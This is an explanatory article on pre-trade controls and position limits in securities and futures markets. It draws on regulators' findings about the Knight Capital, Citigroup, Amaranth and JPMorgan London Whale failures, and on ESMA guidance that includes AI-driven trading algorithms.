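Every broker must have pre-trade controls, but each decides how strict they are. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but sets no amounts. The SEC defended this flexibility by arguing that a broker serving individual investors needs different settings from one serving high-frequency traders. A single limit for all brokers would probably be too strict for some and too loose to matter for others.

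Brokers can no longer skip the checks, but this flexibility still lets them compete for customers by setting thresholds so high that they hardly ever reject an order. A customer who normally trades $1 million a day will never notice a limit of $500 million, and a faulty program could lose a lot of money before reaching it. Keeping thresholds at a useful level depends on brokers' own caution and on regulators, who judge firm by firm what is reasonable.

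The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body that supervises US brokers. *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, describes how firms fall short in practice. The chapter does not give the number of firms with each problem, so it does not show how common each one is. Some firms had set credit, capital or error thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, and some could not show why they had chosen them. Others had ignored how easily the market could absorb an order. An order for 50,000 shares may be routine in a heavily traded stock but severely disruptive in a thinly traded one.

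FINRA also found that some firms changed thresholds during the day without requiring approval, without recording the reason, or without making sure that temporary changes were reversed. Suppose a customer reaches its $1 million limit on a busy afternoon and a broker's employee raises it to $3 million. The increase may be justified, but if nobody lowers the limit again, a fault next month can do three times as much damage before the system stops it. The firm can't rely on the customer for a reminder, since the customer has no reason to complain about a loose limit. FINRA commends firms that have a set process for requesting, approving and documenting such increases, and that test any mechanism that automatically restores the original limits.

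Some firms exempted certain types of order from their price checks, including some aggressively priced ones. These orders are probably the most likely to trigger a price check, so exempting them avoids much inconvenience but removes the check where it matters most. Other firms had several risk systems and did not monitor them together, so a customer could send an excessive number of messages through different connections without any single system detecting a problem.

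FINRA also criticised firms that relied on tools from exchanges or other vendors without understanding how they worked. In some cases a firm had let a trading venue set the financial thresholds for its orders, so nobody at the firm had decided how much it was willing to risk. This defeats the purpose of exclusive control, even if the venue chooses sensible thresholds. The yearly review can also become a formality. Some firms had not documented it properly and had no list of the systems, controls and thresholds they had reviewed.

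Even a carefully chosen price limit can miss a large order that a trading program has split into many small ones. If each small purchase raises the price by 0.1% and the system compares each new order with the latest price, every purchase looks normal. After fifty purchases, though, the price has risen by about 5%. FINRA recommends comparing later orders with a benchmark, such as the price when the first order was sent, which reveals the cumulative effect.

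A firm must also decide what happens when an order exceeds a limit. A *hard block* rejects the order. A *soft block* gives a warning, and a person can then release the order. Soft blocks are useful for orders that are unusual but may be intentional, such as a pension fund's sale of an entire holding. A firm can combine the two, for example by warning at $5 million and rejecting at $20 million.

A soft block restores human approval for a small number of orders, but it also restores the danger that people stop reading the warnings, which contributed to Citigroup's trading error in 2022. FINRA therefore looks for written instructions on how to handle these orders, a record of why staff released each one, and evidence that a supervisor separately reviewed their reasons. These records can also help a firm improve the threshold. If staff release 99 out of 100 blocked orders, either the threshold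 is too strict or they are not examining the orders properly, and the supervisor needs to find out which.

Enforcement can be slow and the penalties small. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a 2026 settlement over a broker's pre-trade controls. The period in question ran from November 2021 to April 2026 and began at Cowen, which later merged into TD Securities. The yearly review should have taken place at least four times in that period. TD Securities agreed to pay the exchange $85,000, little more than the SEC's 2010 estimate of the average broker's annual cost of complying with the rule. A fine of this size is unlikely to worry a large broker. The prospect of losing its own money is a stronger reason to keep its controls in order, although that was not enough at Knight Capital in 2012.

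## Two failures of pre-trade limits: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule took effect, one of its systems traded by mistake for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Both firms had limits far below the size of these errors.

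### Old code on one server

The fault at Knight was in its order router, a program that receives a *parent* order and sends smaller *child* orders to exchanges until it has filled the parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. The function would no longer stop when the parent order was full, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

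In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for individual investors' orders. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused its old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

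When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

The 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to obtain them. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

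Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so the error on the eighth server began to occur on them as well. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

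### A limit connected to nothing

The unwanted trades went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which counts long and short holdings together. But it had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the router, so the position kept growing after it passed $2 million.

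The long and short positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. If they grew at an even rate, that is

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million per second,

and the account passed its limit after 0.8 seconds. The actual rate was probably lower at first, before the technicians' mistake brought in the other servers. Even at a tenth of the average rate, though, the account would have reached $2 million in about eight seconds.

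A much looser limit would also have prevented most of the damage. At the average rate, a cap of $100 million would have stopped the router after 41 seconds. If the loss was proportional to the size of the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million. This is a rough estimate, because some orders already on their way to exchanges would still have traded.

An automatic stop at $2 million might have caused trouble on ordinary days, since the account held positions from several sources. The SEC objected that Knight had not tied the account to a firm-wide capital threshold that would block further orders. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because certain strategies of one trading group already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

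Knight's other automatic checks were in the wrong place or did not cover these orders. Many ran before orders reached the router, and at that point the 212 customer orders were ordinary and gave no grounds for rejection. A price check kept orders within 9.5% of the market quote at the time the parent order arrived, but it did not apply to orders like these 212, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have caught the fault almost immediately, because the trades for a parent order should never add up to more than the parent.

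The remaining check was the staff who watched the firm's positions. Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but their monitoring screen had no automatic alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to know the limits already. The screen also lagged during heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly trace the new ones.

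Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The chief executive did not notice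 that his certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Nobody at Knight had recognised the danger, so the firm neglected an easy precaution that was plainly in its own interest.

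### From $58 million to $444 billion

A person made the initial error at Citigroup's London broker on the morning of 2 May 2022. The firm's two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined it in 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) both describe that morning in detail.

Citigroup had received a request to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of its own exposure, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One tool for assembling such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order management system. The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the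 system created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

The trader did check the size of the basket, but in a field that relied on a price from an external data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1. For 58 million units, the field showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

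Citigroup's automatic limits came next. The bank had set hard blocks at $2 billion and 200 million shares for each order in a basket. Its soft blocks were much lower, at $50 million for each order and $100 million for the whole basket. Another soft block applied to orders larger than 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them concerned hard blocks and the rest soft ones. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list, and it did not give the value because the system lacked the market data to calculate it. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override. A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked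 "OK".

The orders began to reach Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most. To read all the warnings in that time, the trader would have had to go through 40 screens at one per second. Here is what then happened to the orders.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
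| The algorithm did not accept orders, because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

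The damage could have been much worse. The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket, and later controls suspended most of the rest. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day in line with normal trading volumes. Its main purpose was not to catch errors, but it released each order in small slices, so the harm built up more slowly and somebody had time to notice.

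One of the later controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the Covid pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that the 5% threshold would have stopped more orders and reduced the amount sold.

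### Alerts without a response

Citigroup had staff whose job was to notice such errors. The desk that normally monitored the firm's own algorithmic orders was on leave that morning. It had handed over monitoring at 08:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, to a desk that usually looked after external clients' orders. Within six seconds of the first orders reaching the algorithm, the monitoring tool produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. Staff could see from the display that they all came from one trader.

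Nobody on the covering desk escalated these alerts. Its staff noticed the market falling, and they phoned other trading desks and checked news services to find out why, while also answering clients' questions. At first they did not connect the fall with an order from Citigroup.

Another team monitored trading across the firm for signs of a disorderly market. Its system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the value involved. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

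At 09:07, the trader found the error while checking a colleague's booking on a different screen. The screen should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million, which was growing rapidly. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and about three and a half minutes. At the average rate of selling that morning, those minutes account for roughly $350 million of the $1.4 billion sold.

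Citigroup knew before the 2022 accident that its soft blocks were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding them, including in the order system involved in the accident. That November, a trader on the same kind of desk closed a limit-price warning that turned out to be relevant to a fault. The trader said such warnings were common because of problems with market data and limit prices. Traders probably learned to click through the warnings because they saw them so often.

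The PRA also found that traders in another part of the firm had changed a maximum order value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. The traders had not known they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the firm could not rely on the approval process to stop an unwise one.

An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 was more like the one at Knight. Four months earlier, Citigroup's engineers had switched off a check that duplicated one in another system. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the check for duplicate orders, along with checks on price and volume. In May the firm's order router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and it had generated 1,066,493 of them by the time staff stopped it. The exchange detected the abnormal behaviour, but Citigroup's monitoring teams did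 not, because their alerts came from the check that the bug had disabled.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines were larger than Citigroup's trading loss. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, described the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA based its fine on the relevant desks' revenue since May 2013, when Citigroup introduced a hard block on the value of whole baskets for its equivalent desk in New York. Citigroup never extended the block to London.

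### Enforcing a limit and asking about it

In 2022 the New York block was set at $4 billion, almost 70 times what the trader intended to sell. The same block in London would still have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

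Knight's limit was more than strict enough, but no mechanism enforced it. Citigroup had a working mechanism, but most of its limits only triggered a question to a trader who had already decided the order was correct. The trader quickly gave the wrong answer, and the system treated that one answer as permission for all 291 remaining orders.

The two failures therefore needed different repairs. Knight needed an automatic connection between its positions and its router. Another screen or e-mail would have helped little, because its staff could already see that something was wrong. Citigroup needed at least one suitable limit that a trader could not override, as well as fewer and better warnings. If the final box had required the trader to type the value of the basket, they would presumably have entered $58 million, and the system could have compared this with $196 billion.

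Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block for baskets eleven days after the accident and cut the limit on individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes make a repeat very unlikely, but smaller errors could still get past the basket limit. If the trader had typed 500,000 units, the basket would have been worth about $3.8 billion, well over twice what Citigroup sold. A lower limit would catch this error but would also stop more legitimate trades, so the firm still depends partly on soft blocks and monitoring.

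Both firms had also examined their controls piece by piece. Knight had confirmed that its existing checks worked but had not followed an order through the router. Citigroup tested each of its trading systems separately but did not test how orders flowed between them. The PRA thought that tests across systems could have exposed the gaps. A check can pass its own test and still be in the wrong place, or depend on data that another system fails to deliver.

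### What European supervisors concluded

Citigroup's sales took place in 13 European countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In 2024, national regulators and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, reviewed firms' pre-trade controls to follow up on the Nordic crash of 2022. They found that most firms had such controls but that not all of the controls were good. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives more detailed guidance in response. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, so it affects firms mainly through the regulators who use it to judge compliance with existing law.

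That law includes a technical standard called RTS 6, which requires firms that trade by algorithm to have five kinds of pre-trade control:

- price collars, which reject orders at prices outside a set range;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum volume for each order;
- a limit on the number of messages a firm sends to a trading venue;
- a throttle on how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly without a person stepping in.

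A firm may leave out a control that is irrelevant to its trading or that duplicates another, but it must justify this in its yearly self-assessment. It cannot avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order, because ESMA still counts the activity as algorithmic trading if an algorithm has determined the price, timing or quantity. Human approval can therefore only supplement the automatic limits.

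ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A block that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders should not be able to evade a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, and any change to its settings should involve the risk and compliance departments. Soft blocks should have lower thresholds and also alert the staff who monitor trading. To override one, a trader should have to take an active step, such as entering the order details again. This is a sensible response to the single click at Citigroup, but a trader who repeats the same mistake in the same field would still get past the block. Asking for the same information in a different form would be safer.

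The guidance on parent and child orders closely fits Knight's failure. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to both, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent, to prevent loops. But Citigroup's missing limit concerned the combined value of 349 parent orders. A firm could follow this part of the guidance for every order separately and still have no limit on the basket.

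#### Setting and reviewing thresholds

ESMA leaves each firm to set its own thresholds, as the American rule does. It expects firms to use a documented method and quantitative data, and to take account of their type of trading, the instruments and venues involved, their risk tolerance and market conditions. It also expects trading, risk and compliance staff to choose the thresholds together.

Firms should review thresholds often enough to keep them current and record how many times each control is triggered. Firms can't tell from these counts alone whether a limit is too loose, because even a well-chosen limit on catastrophic errors should almost never stop an order.

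ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure how their own orders affect prices during the day and to adjust their limits accordingly. Citigroup's staff might have learned from such a measurement why the market was falling. But automatically relaxing limits whenever prices become volatile can be dangerous, because an erroneous order can itself cause the volatility.

RTS 6 requires both the trader responsible for an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader to monitor it in real time. The head of a trading desk is not independent enough to serve as the second monitor, and an IT department normally lacks the power to challenge a trader. Citigroup had several people monitoring its trades but still relied on the trader to find the error. ESMA also asks for written procedures for responding to repeated alerts, which are probably at least as important as a second team.

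#### Testing after changes

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include changes to how an algorithm sets prices, the markets it trades in, its risk limits and an outside data feed. Another example is retraining a machine-learning component, a part of the program that derives its behaviour from data. Retraining can change what the program does even if nobody edits its code.

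The definition is broad, but it doesn't specify how large a change has to be. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if weekly recalibrations each increase a model's typical order by 2%, no single update looks important, but the orders double in size in 35 weeks. To detect this, the firm has to compare the current model with the last version it fully tested, not just with last week's.

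Knight's 2005 change to Power Peg seems to qualify as material, since it altered when the program stopped trading. But a firm's list of the algorithms it uses may leave out a function it has abandoned. In that case, the requirement to retest would have helped only if somebody had remembered that the old code could still run.

Firms must also test whether their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades they handled in the previous six months. This is relevant to Knight's monitoring screen, which became unreliable when staff needed it. A runaway program may exceed even this volume, so the automatic stop is safer if it does not depend on the overloaded system.

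#### Outsourced algorithms and AI

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. ESMA expects it to have access to test documents and records, to help choose the settings of the pre-trade controls, and to be able to suspend the algorithm without asking the supplier. If a firm can't directly control part of the supplier's system, it can rely on a contract in which the supplier promises to meet the legal requirements. The firm's own limits and its power to disconnect are more valuable, because a contract lets the firm sue the supplier but won't stop a faulty order.

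Neither RTS 6 nor the wider EU law on financial markets mentions AI specifically. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is reviewed every year. ESMA therefore applies the existing trading rules. Firms should consider AI in their yearly self-assessment, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA infers that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult when the AI is a large neural network.

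The briefing describes firms that use AI to generate trading signals, such as a prediction that a price will rise, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders without human involvement. ESMA wants firms to set their limits with the full range of possible signals in mind, including those from systems that can give different outputs for the same input. A maximum order value works the same way whether an order comes from a neural network or a typing error, but a good threshold is harder to choose for a program whose normal behaviour is difficult to predict. If a firm bases the threshold on past orders, retraining the model may soon make those orders a poor guide.

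## Position limits: Amaranth in 2006 and JPMorgan in 2012

A *position limit* caps how large a holding a trader may build up in one contract or market. A check on order size tests each order separately, so it would let a trader buy 500 contracts a day in small orders and hold 10,000 after 20 trading days. A position limit of 5,000 would stop him after ten days. The credit thresholds in the market access rule also apply to cumulative exposure, but each broker counts only the business it handles. A position limit applies to the trader's total across all his brokers, provided that the enforcer can find out that total.

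Position limits are most common in futures markets. A *futures contract* commits the seller to deliver a set quantity of a good in a certain month at an agreed price. The buyer is *long* and gains if the price rises, while the seller is *short* and gains if it falls. Most traders get out of their contracts before delivery by making the opposite trade.

### From deliverable supply to a limit

A trader with a very large long position can corner a market as delivery approaches. Suppose sellers could deliver 24 million bushels of a grain at the places the contract allows, enough for 4,800 contracts of 5,000 bushels each. If one trader holds 6,000 contracts, the sellers can't deliver everything they owe him, so some of them must buy back their contracts at whatever price he demands.

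The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, therefore sets its limits for the delivery period at no more than a quarter of the deliverable supply. In this example, the highest possible limit is

24,000,000 / 5,000 × 25% = 1,200 contracts.

A trader at the limit of 1,200 contracts can claim 6 million bushels from a supply of 24 million. After a bad harvest, the same position might amount to half the supply. The limits do not adjust automatically (law firm commentary on Mondaq, 2020), so the CFTC has to notice the change and act.

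The CFTC's rule *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), which the commission approved in October 2020, covers contracts on 25 physical commodities. Nine are farm products that already had federal limits, and the other 16 include natural gas. The rule also covers linked futures and options, and equivalent *swaps*, contracts that pay out price changes in cash. The new limits took effect in stages, ending with swaps in January 2023 (Mondaq, *Effective and Compliance Dates Set for New CFTC Position Limits*). For the 16 newly covered commodities, the federal limits apply only in the *spot month*, the month in which a contract becomes deliverable (DLA Piper, 2021).

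A trader could evade a limit by spreading his position over several accounts, so the CFTC generally adds together all the accounts that a person controls or in which he owns at least 10%. It makes exceptions for businesses that trade independently of their owner.

Companies that use futures to hedge against price changes can get an exemption from position limits. A merchant with 20 million bushels in store may want to sell 4,000 contracts to lock in a price. If the price then rises, he loses on the contracts but gains on the grain. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Adopts Final Rule for Position Limits* (2020) lists further exemptions, including some for spreads between related contracts and for certain positions arising from financial distress. The rule also ended older exemptions for "risk management", according to Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*. Each exemption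 requires somebody to judge what a position is for, which is harder for a bank's portfolio than for a merchant who holds the grain.

Exchanges also use *accountability levels*, which resemble soft blocks. A trader may exceed the level, but must then explain the position if the exchange asks and reduce it if ordered to. Positions usually build up over days or weeks, so the exchange has much more time to think than the Citigroup trader had, but it still needs the right information and must be willing to order a reduction.

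### Amaranth and the second exchange

Amaranth Advisors was a hedge fund with about $8 billion that dominated US trading in natural gas contracts in 2006. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructs the fund's trading from the records of the two main exchanges, the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE).

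Demand for gas peaks in winter, so gas for winter delivery usually costs more than gas for summer delivery. Amaranth was betting that this price difference, or *spread*, would widen. By the end of July 2006, it held roughly these positions:

| Delivery month | Position in contracts |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | short 60,000 |
| October 2006 | short 42,000 |
| December 2006 | long 29,000 |
| January 2007 | long 80,000 |
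| March 2007 | long 60,000 |
| April 2007 | short 80,000 |

NYMEX had a fixed limit of 1,000 contracts, but only for a contract's last three days of trading. Before then, it had accountability levels of 12,000 contracts in any one month and 12,000 net across all months. The net figure subtracts short positions from long ones. Amaranth's six positions added up to 351,000 contracts, but they gave it a net short position of only 13,000, barely above the level. In August the fund assured NYMEX that it had almost no net risk.

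That was true only if all gas prices moved together. Between 25 August and 21 September, the spread between the March and April 2007 contracts fell from $2.49 to $0.58 per million British thermal units, and each contract covers 10,000 such units. On 60,000 pairs of contracts, the loss would be

60,000 × 10,000 × $1.91 = about $1.15 billion.

The loss on 12,000 pairs would have been $229 million. A firm cap on each month's position would therefore have limited the loss, which a cap on the net position could not do.

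NYMEX often responded to Amaranth's growth by raising the levels. At the start of June, the fund was net long by about 34,000 contracts, and NYMEX had already raised its level for long positions to 23,000. A compliance official recommended raising it to 40,000. Two weeks later he reported that Amaranth held between 41% and 79% of all outstanding futures in five delivery months. When NYMEX included options and swaps in both Amaranth's position and the size of the market, these shares fell to between 16% and 39%, and it took no action.

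The fixed limit was not very firm either. An exemption raised Amaranth's limit to 2,500 contracts, but in February the fund held 3,646 as the March contract neared expiry. NYMEX's rules did not count a first breach as a violation, so the fund received a warning letter. It exceeded the limit again in May and received another.

On 8 August NYMEX finally told Amaranth to reduce its September position, then about 45% of outstanding futures, and explained that it was generally comfortable with a trader holding up to about a third. Amaranth had been moving contracts from September into October, and said it had thought the exchange was worried only about the month nearest delivery. NYMEX objected to the October position as well. By 11 August the fund had cut its September futures to about 22,000, or 29% of the total, and NYMEX told the fund it was comfortable with that share.

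Meanwhile, Amaranth was adding to its positions on ICE. ICE's gas swaps had almost the same prices as NYMEX's futures and served the same purposes, but a 2000 law had exempted electronic energy exchanges from the CFTC's oversight. ICE therefore had no position limits, an advantage that Brian Hunter, Amaranth's chief energy trader, had mentioned to another trader in April. By 21 August the fund was short about 56,000 September contracts and 113,000 October contracts across the two exchanges. By 29 August, the last day of trading in the September contract, its September position had grown to about 105,000 contracts.

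NYMEX also could no longer see all of the risk it was trying to reduce. On 24 July about three quarters of Amaranth's September position was on NYMEX. By late August, according to its traders, all the fund's remaining September contracts were ICE swaps. NYMEX had no routine access to ICE's records, so in its own figures the order would have appeared to have worked.

A limit on only one of two interchangeable markets determines where a trader takes a risk, but not how much risk he takes. A partial limit can still help if the other market is too small or expensive to absorb the position, but ICE was neither. For most of 29 August, more September contracts traded there than on NYMEX.

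The exchange's intervention also affected prices that day. NYMEX had asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the last half hour, when it calculates a contract's final price, so Amaranth, the largest seller, finished selling at about 1:15 p.m. The largest buyer, a hedge fund called Centaurus, kept buying. Without Amaranth's sales to absorb those purchases, the September price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour. The rise may have been partly a correction, since Centaurus believed that September gas had been too cheap. Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day.

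Amaranth's lenders and creditors eventually imposed the limit that the exchanges had not. Traders must deposit *margin*, money that covers their possible losses, and the deposit rises as their positions grow or lose value. Amaranth's margin on both exchanges passed $2.5 billion at the end of August and $3 billion on 8 September. It could no longer afford to support prices by buying more. On 20 September it sold its energy positions to the hedge fund Citadel and to JPMorgan Chase, the bank that handled its trades and would have been liable for its unpaid debts. Unlike NYMEX's limits, margin requirements applied across both exchanges, but they constrained Amaranth only once its position was too large to sell without heavy losses.

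### Whether position limits reduce price distortion

The subcommittee concluded that Amaranth had distorted gas prices for months. On 31 July, when the March–April spread rose sharply, the fund accounted for about two thirds of NYMEX's trading in both contracts. Supply and demand had hardly changed. On 17 September John Arnold, the head of Centaurus, told Hunter that the spread was still at about $1 only because of Amaranth's position. Arnold, who wanted to buy at a low price, offered between 45 and 60 cents. Four days later, with Amaranth out of the market, the spread was 58 cents.

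Some observers concluded that the market had worked, because a reckless trader had ruined himself without bringing down others. The subcommittee replied that utilities had already bought winter gas at inflated prices and passed the cost on to their customers. Its evidence for this is stronger for the spreads than for gas prices in general. It admitted that it could not determine how much Amaranth's selling had contributed to the September contract's fall in late August, because the price of physical gas was falling too.

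Even if a dominant trader distorts prices, limits on traders in general may not make prices more accurate. Giberson's *Senate Considers Expanding Regulatory Power to Counter 'excessive Speculation' in Gas Market* reports market analysts' predictions that closer oversight would do little to reduce price spikes. *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility* (Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris, 2016) examined traders' positions from 2005 to 2009 and found little evidence that speculators destabilised futures markets. It also found that hedge funds' trading tended to reduce volatility. These results are evidence against the idea that speculation is usually harmful, and so against very tight limits. But they describe the average behaviour of many funds and do not rule out harm from a single fund that holds half the market.

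The main objection to position limits is that they reduce *liquidity*, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. A utility that wants to fix the price of next winter's gas needs someone to sell it a contract. If no producer wants to sell that day, a speculator may, but if he has reached his limit, the utility has to pay more or go without protection. Lee explains in a summary of the 2020 rule that Congress told the CFTC to prevent excessive speculation while preserving enough liquidity for hedgers.

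The lack of a position limit can also reduce liquidity. Traders told the subcommittee that many smaller firms had considered the winter spreads overpriced in the summer of 2006 but were reluctant to bet against them. Amaranth had shown that it could push the spreads higher, which would have forced those firms to deposit more margin. Other companies said that extreme price swings had made hedging more expensive. A limit that stops only a few dominant traders may therefore bring more trading partners into a market than it keeps out. This is a reason to set a high limit, but it isn't enough to determine the exact level.

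The law has since become stricter. In 2008 Congress gave the CFTC power over swaps such as ICE's when they play a significant part in setting prices, and the 2020 rule applies to equivalent swaps wherever they trade. Two gaps remain for natural gas. According to Mondaq, the limits on cash-settled gas contracts apply to each exchange separately, so a trader can hold the maximum on each, though this is still much safer than having no limit on one exchange. The second gap, which is probably more important, is that the federal gas limits apply only in the spot month. They would not have restricted Amaranth's March and April contracts in the summer of 2006, and for those months the market still depends on the exchanges' own rules.

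The CFTC adopted the rule by three votes to two, as Mondaq's *CFTC Finalizes Rules on Position Limits, Phase VI Margin Requirements* reports. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against it, had been counsel to the subcommittee when it investigated Amaranth.

### JPMorgan's limits on itself

In 2012 JPMorgan, which had bought part of Amaranth's energy positions in 2006, lost billions of dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and its London team traded the derivatives. Their portfolio was supposed to protect the bank in a credit crisis. It roughly tripled in the first three months of 2012, to $157 billion, and other traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale.

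A task force of the bank's own managers published a report on the loss in January 2013, and the Senate subcommittee published its report two months later. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, questioned the task force's independence because its view of chief executive Jamie Dimon's responsibility matched Dimon's own. The task force's account of the technical failures is more credible, since these are embarrassing for the bank.

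One of the bank's main limits was on *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the CIO introduced a new model, and the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were still growing. The bank had in effect doubled the risk that the CIO could take under the same limit.

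The task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the correct result is 1 / 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gives 1 / 5, or 20%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility in the model and so lowered the VaR. In May the bank returned to its old model and corrected the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

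Other measures had indicated trouble. According to the subcommittee, the CIO breached its risk limits and warning thresholds more than 330 times between January and April, about four times per trading day. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose from a very small change in the cost of insuring against defaults. By April the CIO had exceeded it by more than 1,000%. Staff argued that the measure was unsuitable and should be replaced, and they let the positions grow. In late February another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk officer in the CIO dismissed the figure as unreliable.

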